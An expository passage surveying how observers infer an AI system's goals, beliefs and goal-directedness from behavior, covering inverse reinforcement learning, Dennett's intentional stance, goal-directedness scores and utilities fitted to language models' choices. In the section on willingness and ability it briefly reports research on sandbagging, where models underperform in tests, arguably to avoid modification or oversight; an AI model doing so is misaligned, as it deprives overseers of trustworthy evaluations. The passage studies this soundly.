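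Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some such assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone.

### What an agent's code and training add

Observers of an AI system can often look at more than its behavior. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain her call.

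We could read Alice's code to see which program she runs. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for that chance, and its name doesn't prove that it does, just as an engraving on machine A's case wouldn't. We would have to check what changes the variable and what the program does with it. A brain or a trained neural network doesn't even have named variables to start from.

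Knowing how developers trained a system also helps somewhat. If training selected a network for high reward, we can assume it is good at getting that reward in situations like those in training, but it may not want the reward, as the agent in the maze with red doors showed. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar shortcut for people, which would explain human biases as efficient uses of limited thinking in our ancestors' environments. This might tell us a lot about human planners, but it assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is certainly false.

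### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data, given a few of the missing assumptions. They simulated people moving around small grids with rewards and penalties, where a move sometimes took them sideways instead. Some were overconfident about where a move would take them and took risky shortcuts, others were too cautious, and others could see only nearby rewards. Some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while others foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.

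A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and returning a policy. The researchers could adjust the network until its policies matched a person's behavior, then hold it fixed and adjust the rewards. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, but that assumption isn't enough, because the network could still learn to minimize the negative of the true reward. One version of the method therefore learned the planner first, from tasks where the rewards were known, and another pushed the network toward optimal planning from the start.

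Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors worsened the estimates far more than learning the biases improved them, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. These results are for the networks of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve as these networks got better at planning.

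A known bias can even make an agent's goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from its choice which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference to an observer who knows it is optimistic.

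An observer will never know exactly what planner an agent uses to turn its goals into behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. They therefore ask how wrong a model of behavior can be before the inferred reward becomes badly wrong. In earlier experiments they cite, wrong models caused large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

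### Two world models for one medical AI

Even if we know an agent's goal and that it chooses rationally, we may not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can then predict. They represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and so what would happen if someone changed one of them. They claim only that such a model can track the agent's behavior, not that the agent literally contains one. They call an agent grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows from each of its decisions there.

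In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It is grounded in the hospital where it learned. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only some patients have naturally. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, and types 1 and 4 already have that blood pressure. The table shows whether each type recovers under treatment 0 and treatment 1, in that order:

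| Patient type | Without the second drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, the models make the same predictions for every patient, so an AI with either one would choose treatment 1 and see the same results. With the drug, their predictions still match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure it doesn't change. There are no data on how the other three types would respond at their new blood pressure, and here the models' predictions differ. An AI with the first model would keep using treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0. Both AIs have the same goal, so knowing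 an AI's goal isn't enough to predict which treatment it will choose.

### What the observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if we can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. We can rule out a decision d* only if another decision d is better in every causal model compatible with the data.

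Their first theorem says exactly when this is possible for a grounded agent, if the change consists of fixing some variable Z at a value z. In the medical example, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the condition is

$$P_d(Y=1,Z=z)\;-\;\big[P_{d^*}(Y=1,Z=z)+1-P_{d^*}(Z=z)\big]\;>\;0$$

where Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. The first term is the worst case for d, in which it fails for every patient who doesn't naturally have blood pressure z. The bracket is the best case for d*, in which it cures all of them. If d in its worst case still beats d* in its best case, the AI won't choose d*.

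For the medical AI, treatment 1 cures at least 0.4 of patients who take the drug, and treatment 0 cures at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the difference is −0.4. In the other direction, treatment 0 cures at least 0.2 and treatment 1 at most 1, so the difference is −0.8. Both are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90 percent of patients already had the new blood pressure, and that the patients in this group cured by treatment 1 made up 80 percent of the total, and those cured by treatment 0 made up 20 percent. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 0.8 and treatment 0 at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The difference would be 0.5, and we could rule out treatment 0.

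If the condition fails for every alternative to d*, we can construct one compatible model that favors d* and another that doesn't, so analyzing the same data differently wouldn't help. The condition is easier to meet when the new value was common in the data. In the corridor, the charger was never in cell 1 during the original runs, so the difference is −1, its lowest possible value, and we can't rule out a step in either direction.

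Data from more environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't rule out any decision if the AI knows that some variable will behave differently and the nature of the change is completely unknown. They also prove that we can't tell from an AI's behavior whether it believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

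The main results assume that the observer can see the utility the AI is maximizing. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of a healthy patient, and nothing ties this to actual recovery, we can predict nothing about its choice in the new situation. If it counts at least 90 percent of recovered patients as healthy under each treatment and at each blood pressure, the two differences in the medical example have lower bounds of −0.64 and −0.82 instead of −0.4 and −0.8. So uncertainty about the goal adds to uncertainty about beliefs, but it adds less if we know something about how the goal relates to an outcome we can measure.

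### Estimating preferences and beliefs together

Economists have long tried to infer both preferences and beliefs from people's choices. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for an agent with five states and two actions, as in the corridor. The data can provide the agent's policy, which has 5 free numbers, but its discount factor, rewards and beliefs about transitions have 56. The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This assumption rules out mistaken beliefs, such as the graduate student's belief about how long her paper would take.

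Sometimes it makes more sense to assume the reward and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that estimated how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They also had to limit the forms the players' beliefs could take. A serve that looked like a mistake could then count as evidence of a wrong belief, since the server was unlikely to want to lose.

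With enough control over the choices on offer, an experimenter can measure a person's utilities first and then her beliefs. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives a procedure for doing this when her beliefs vary from one occasion to the next. The experimenter starts with prizes that don't depend on what happens, so beliefs are irrelevant and choices reveal utilities. Bets come next. For example, every morning Ana might choose between a bicycle if it rains and a 30 percent chance of a bicycle regardless of the weather. If she takes the bet on rain on 70 percent of mornings, then, ties aside, she thinks rain is more than 30 percent likely on 70 percent of mornings. Repeating this with other chances gives the full distribution of her beliefs. The paper proves that no other distribution fits her choices, but the proof, like Savage's theorem, assumes that a prize is worth the same to her in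 any weather.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences along with reasoning errors. Three language models played games about shared resources against a scripted partner. A model that contributes little might give little weight to its partner's outcome, or it might plan only one step ahead or discount the future. The paper estimates all of these together, so that uncertainty about how a model decides carries over into the estimates of its preferences.

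Their method makes the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs. It starts by favoring explanations close to full utility maximization, and it assumes that a higher value never makes an action less likely, which excludes an agent that seeks the worst outcome. It also takes beliefs about the partner as given. The prompt told each model what rule the partner would follow, and the method assumes that the model used that rule when planning. If a model misunderstood the rule, the error could look like a preference or a lapse.

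Abels and colleagues checked the method by instructing the models to adopt particular priorities. The estimated priorities correlated with the instructed ones at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.423 in a game about using up a common resource. In the second game, the models may have followed the instruction less faithfully, or the fitted account of their reasoning may have been wrong.

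## The intentional stance and measures of goal-directedness

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that a system has some goal and try to find out which one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when we should describe a system as having goals at all. He argued that this depends on how well the description predicts the system's behavior, and AI researchers have since turned his idea into formulas for scoring how goal-directed behavior is.

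### Three stances

Dennett described three strategies for predicting a system. On the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. On the design stance, we ignore most of the physics and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. On the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Most people play chess against a computer this way. They expect it to take an undefended queen, though they know nothing about its code. This saves a lot of work, but the prediction can fail if the program has a bug.

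A thermostat is about the simplest device that the intentional stance fits. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and turns on the heating because it believes the room is colder, or we can say that it closes a switch below 20 degrees. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that these descriptions are about equally simple. Dennett noted that little connects an ordinary thermostat's "wants" to rooms or heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. If we gave it cameras, several ways to heat a house and the ability to order fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit. He didn't think there was a sharp point at which such a device would begin to have real beliefs.

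One worry is that the intentional stance fits everything. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considered treating a lectern as an agent that wants to stay at the center of the civilized world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that without attributing any wants to it. Likewise, we can predict that the robot will twitch without giving it a utility function.

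### Wants as patterns in behavior

Dennett's positive case begins with imaginary Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the paths of their particles. When a stockbroker orders some shares, the Martians correctly predict each movement of her fingers and vibration of her voice. But she could have placed the same order by letter, or by telling a colleague, and the particles would then have moved quite differently. Anyone who knows she wants the shares can see what these cases have in common. Dennett thought Martians who couldn't see it would be missing something real about her, even though none of their predictions were wrong.

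*Real Patterns* (1991) explains what they would be missing. Dennett held that data contain a real pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots arranged in black and white stripes, except that nine dots have the wrong color. A complete list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. We could instead describe the stripes in a sentence and list the nine exceptions, using about ten bits for each. This description is shorter, so the stripes are a real pattern even though the picture doesn't match them perfectly.

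Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and predicting where a glider will go is much easier than applying the rule to every cell. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of such groups. An observer who treated this computer as a chess player could guess its next move in seconds, while working it out cell by cell would take an astronomical number of steps.

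On this view, wants are patterns in behavior. If treating a system as wanting something predicts its behavior well, and with less effort than the alternatives, there may be no further fact about whether it wants that thing. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same person's behavior, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no way to settle which observer was right.

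This position has several strengths. We attribute wants to each other every day without looking inside anyone's head, and our predictions are usually good. The requirement to save effort also rules out trivial utility functions. And Dennett could accept, as a fact about their design, that machine C stores a target and machine B doesn't. He would deny only that "it wants the charger" has to be a claim about such a target. Someone who agrees with him about the word "want" can therefore still ask whether a system has an internal objective, and may need to know.

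### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. Its answers are as good as the programmers could make them, but it does nothing except match strings of letters. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behavior is intelligent therefore depends on the process that produces it.

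We can build a small version for the corridor. The charger can be in any of five cells and the machine in any of the other four, so a table with 20 rows can list the correct direction for every case. A machine that looks up each step in this table will reach the charger wherever we put it. The description "it wants the charger" predicts the machine's moves perfectly and is shorter than the table, but the machine has no map and doesn't compare routes or store a target.

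A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation has 30 replies and each could sensibly be any of 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>60</sup> conversations to store, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real machine that talks well must use much less storage, so it must have some internal organization that lets it work out answers. This seems right, and it means that good behavior across a wide range of situations is evidence about a machine's internal organization. But Block's argument requires only that we can coherently imagine the machine. If its success would not settle whether it is intelligent, then intelligence isn't the same thing as success. The reply also doesn't establish what the internal organization must be, and that organization need not include a stored target.

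Philosophers who share Block's concern with inner processes are often representationalists. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske require a believer to have an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the right causal role. A similar requirement for desires comes close to the working definition of an internal objective. Dennett's opposing view is called interpretationism.

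### Beliefs and desires in language models

An interpretationist attributes beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Goldstein and Levinstein find that agents built on language models fit this scheme quite naturally. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and tries something else when its plan fails. It often writes out the plan before following it.

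Goldstein and Levinstein also see several complications. The user's prompt supplies the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. They cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They think instability is the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means.

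Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Perhaps every conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. Or perhaps the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. Almost any answer could count as an attempt to please someone, so this second hypothesis predicts little until we say in advance what would please this user. They leave the question open and recommend testing whether a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt.

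They expect the representationalist's question to be easier to answer, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internal activity. They think the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong, but it remains unclear whether these representations guide behavior steadily enough to count as beliefs or desires.

Language models can invent a name for something they have just made up. The name can't get its reference from the training text, since nobody there used it for that thing, but its reference would be easy to explain if the model intended to refer to the thing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that if interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This would count against the view that a language model is a cultural technology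 like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires. Lederman and Mahowald stress that their conclusion would imply nothing about consciousness, and that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also start from what models visibly do, such as answering questions. They object to sceptics who show that a model predicts text and then conclude that it is "just" a text predictor. A basketball player, for example, can be other things too. Similarly, the simplicity of Elsie's parts doesn't by itself show that she had no goals.

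### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" hypothesis describes it by a utility function and assumes that it usually takes the best action. If both kinds of hypothesis start with equal weight, then after observing some behavior,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{device})}$$

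They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device model treats the triangle as reacting only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts. All moves start out equally likely, so the model gives the first move in each context a probability of one in four. If the triangle repeats that move in the same context, the model gives it a probability of two in five, then three in six, and so on. The agent model treats the triangle as wanting to reach one of the balloons and sometimes making mistakes.

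The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better prediction:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
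| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A difference of 6.9, as in the second row, means that the path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The slow trip to a balloon also counts as an agent's, because the route was hard to find and a simple set of reactions would be unlikely to lead there.

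The fourth and fifth rows describe the same path, but the verdict reverses when we allow agents to change goals. The set of possible goals also matters. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals an agent could have. The random path was classified as a device with 92 percent probability, although neither description predicted it well.

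Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing these short lists with all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a planner to its description, so the advantage of calling it an agent is at most the penalty for the planner's length. They could increase the advantage by penalizing slow programs, but then everything might look like an agent, since the time agents spend planning would not be penalized. To correct this, they suggest penalizing long utility functions more heavily. They call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

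An agent in this sense does not have to plan. One example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go program, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The comparison favors the short description whether or not anything inside the network represents winning.

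### A score for the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a continuous measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The more a utility function improves on random guessing in predicting a system's policy, the higher the system's MEG.

To make predictions from a utility function U, we need to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume as little as possible beyond the goal. In a Markov decision process, these are the policies π<sub>β</sub> of maximum-entropy agents, where a higher β again means fewer bad choices and β = 0 means random ones. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

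$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

where n is the number of actions available at each step.

Suppose a mouse finds cheese to its left or its right with equal probability, and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80 percent chance of going toward the cheese, which happens when β = log 2. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability of its choices is

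$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx-0.50$$

A random guess has a log probability of log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the highest score possible for one choice between two options. The scale of the utilities does not affect the score, since β adjusts to it.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because perfect avoidance is no accident either, and they note that the score could be given a negative sign in such cases. Without that change, we can't tell from the score alone whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

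We can also search for the utility function with the highest score when we don't know what the goal might be. MacDermott and colleagues did both in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the agent has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. They made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, and each time they scored an optimal policy:

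| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any reward over squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true reward generally scores lower when the task is easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts it better. So with four goal squares, the highest-scoring goal was narrower than the one for which the policy was optimal. (In the first row, the search failed to find a reward as good as the true one. It guarantees only a lower bound.)

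Mistakes reduced the scores sharply. When the policy made a random move about one time in ten, its score for the true reward was only 2.4, although the best score for any reward was still 26.1. This is probably because π<sub>β</sub> makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little, while random moves are just as common at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. A system that is clearly heading for the goal can therefore get a low score because its errors follow an unusual pattern.

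### The system's own actions and intermediate aims

A score depends heavily on what the utility function may take into account. If it may depend on the system's own actions, the trivial utility function fits any deterministic policy. As β grows, π<sub>β</sub> predicts every action with a probability approaching 1, and the policy gets the maximum score of log n per step. The twitching robot does as well by this standard as the best chess program. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. They recommend using a utility function that depends on the effects of the system's actions and not on the actions themselves. But the score may be misleadingly low if the utility function leaves out the effect the system aims at.

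Even with a sensible choice of variables, the measure can't distinguish the three machines in the corridor. A machine that starts in cell 1 can reach the charger in four steps only by stepping right every time. A, B and C all do so, and each gets the maximum score for reaching the charger in time, 4 × 0.69 = 2.77.

The measure also has trouble telling means from ends. Suppose machine C really wants a full battery, and that docking fills the battery nine times out of ten. If the machine can affect its battery only by docking, then a utility of 1 for a full battery gives every policy the same expected utility as 0.9 for docking. Both goals make identical predictions and get identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version. Whenever a system can influence some outcome T only through S, we can define

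$$U_S(s)=\sum_t P(T=t\mid S=s)\,U_T(t)$$

so any score that the system gets for T is also available for S. They call S a pseudo-terminal goal. This is convenient for an observer, who doesn't have to follow a system for years to find evidence that it is goal-directed. An agent that is directed at next week's state of the world must look at least as directed at tomorrow's. But the same theorem means that an intermediate aim can look like a final one. To tell them apart, we would have to break the link between them, for example by cutting the charger's power and letting the machine find out.

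### Willingness and ability

A poor result can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

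A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. Each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent, but the model can measure as often as it likes.

With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model can measure blocks almost perfectly when that is its only task, but its towers average 16.5 centimeters. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6. If it measured so poorly that it couldn't be expected to average more than 16.5, its score for the same towers would be 1.

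Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on each part of a task separately. For the tower, they recorded the model's errors in measuring single blocks, then simulated 10,000 attempts in which it made errors of that size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

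Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. One of its readings was 11.32 centimeters, taller than any block could be. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Longer prompts didn't explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

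The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. But it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model pursuing speed would do better to measure each block only once. A low score could therefore result as easily from pursuing a different goal as from having no goal.

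A high score is also ambiguous if a model hides its abilities. Arghal and colleagues cite research on sandbagging, in which models perform below their ability in tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that deliberately measured badly in both the separate test and the full task would seem to lack the ability, and its score could still be close to 1.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

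Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their variations on the mouse and cheese example, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a mouse wandering at random does as well as it can. They conclude that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

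MEG doesn't have this result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function whose value it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is then the highest possible score, so all behavior is equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This is true, but a score of 0 means there is no evidence of a goal.

They think a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes is a harder case. The mouse does make choices, and they suspect that the verdict depends on how we model those choices. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The measure then uses only the most random policy for its predictions, so the mouse again scores 0 for reaching the black hole. If we let utility depend on the route as well, a mouse that always goes left may score highly, but for going left rather than for reaching the black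 hole.

Everitt and colleagues' measure is undefined for the mouse, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might handle such cases better because it takes a system's limits into account. The mouse can't do better than chance, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero.

Their objection about granularity is more serious. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it go for cream cheese, or for cheese it could eat only tomorrow? We can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's behavior so far may not show whether the condition belongs there. The theorem about pseudo-terminal goals states one form of this problem precisely, and CliffWorld is another example, since the narrower goal scored higher than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score depends on the choice of variables and applies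 only to the situations in which they observed the system. Observing the mouse in new situations could settle many of these questions, such as whether it would eat cream cheese. Others, such as whether it wants cheese for its own sake or to relieve hunger, may require evidence about the mouse itself as well as its movements.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice, each of which reacts to the other. If one mouse runs away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations for such cases grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a practical limit, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that even their single-agent calculations may become intractable in large environments. But a quantity that is hard to calculate may still have a definite value. If we hold one mouse's policy fixed, we can treat that mouse as part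 of the environment and score the other in the usual way.

Rajcic and Søgaard think such a score describes the fit between a formal model and a system. The researchers who designed the measures largely agree, since Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. But a quantity that depends on a choice of reference can still be objective once we make that choice. A train has one speed relative to the ground and another relative to a passing train, and we can measure both. Similarly, once we fix the variables, the situations and the family of predictions, the mouse's score is 0.19 for everyone.

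Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without assuming that any of them has an internal goal. Such simulations could reveal dangerous behavior that a test with one agent in a small grid would miss. But to predict what those agents would do outside the simulation, we would still need to choose which description of their behavior to extrapolate.

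## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of times which of two outcomes it would prefer, then fit a utility function to the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models, found the answers surprisingly orderly, and concluded that language models have value systems, which may also guide what they do. Several experiments in 2026 tested how orderly the answers are and whether they predict any other behavior.

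### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, since some models tend to choose one letter regardless of the options.

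They then used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose every variance is ½, and a model chooses a horse over a kayak 69 percent of the time and a New York apartment over the horse 84 percent of the time. The horse's average utility is then 0.5 above the kayak's, and the apartment's is 1 above the horse's. That puts the apartment 1.5 above the kayak, so the model should choose it over the kayak 93 percent of the time. We can test this prediction by leaving that pair out of the fitting.

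Unlike the twitching robot's utility function, this one could easily fail to match the choices, because the fit can adjust only 500 averages and 500 variances to cover 124,750 pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. They also measured how often the choices among three outcomes formed a cycle, which violates transitivity. Cycles would occur in a quarter of all triples if a coin toss settled each pair, but they occurred in fewer than 1 percent in the largest models.

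### Lotteries, open questions and internal activity

Larger models also came closer to expected utility theory. The researchers fitted a utility to each gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars and otherwise nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by probability. The difference shrank as models got larger, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with an election that has several possible winners.

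These results all come from "A" or "B" answers. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the question's format, but the models are still only stating preferences about hypothetical choices.

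Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes, small models that predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity the outcome produces in a language model. In larger language models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the ordinary fit did. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utilities. But a language model computes its answers from this activity, so the activity must contain some information about them. A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses that information for anything beyond producing those answers.

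*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) adds a causal test. Its probes predict utilities fitted to the task choices of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Pushing the internal activity along the direction a probe had found changed which tasks the model chose. The direction therefore helps produce the kind of choices used to find it, which a probe alone could not establish.

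A single network can also yield many utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician, fitted utilities to its choices, and repeated this for other politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The Sanders utilities don't show that the network wants what Sanders wants. The utilities fitted without such a prompt may likewise describe the assistant character its developers trained it to play.

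### When a model has no preference

The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between lives. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

The curve rises slowly, so a modest difference in utility corresponds to a large ratio of lives. For example, if a is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 between their values of b gives a ratio of ten to one.

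A forced choice may also turn a very weak leaning into an apparent preference. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with no preference between two nations still has to name one, and may do so because of faint associations with the names. They cite an experiment by Ariba Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4o was given a neutral option in such comparisons and chose it every time.

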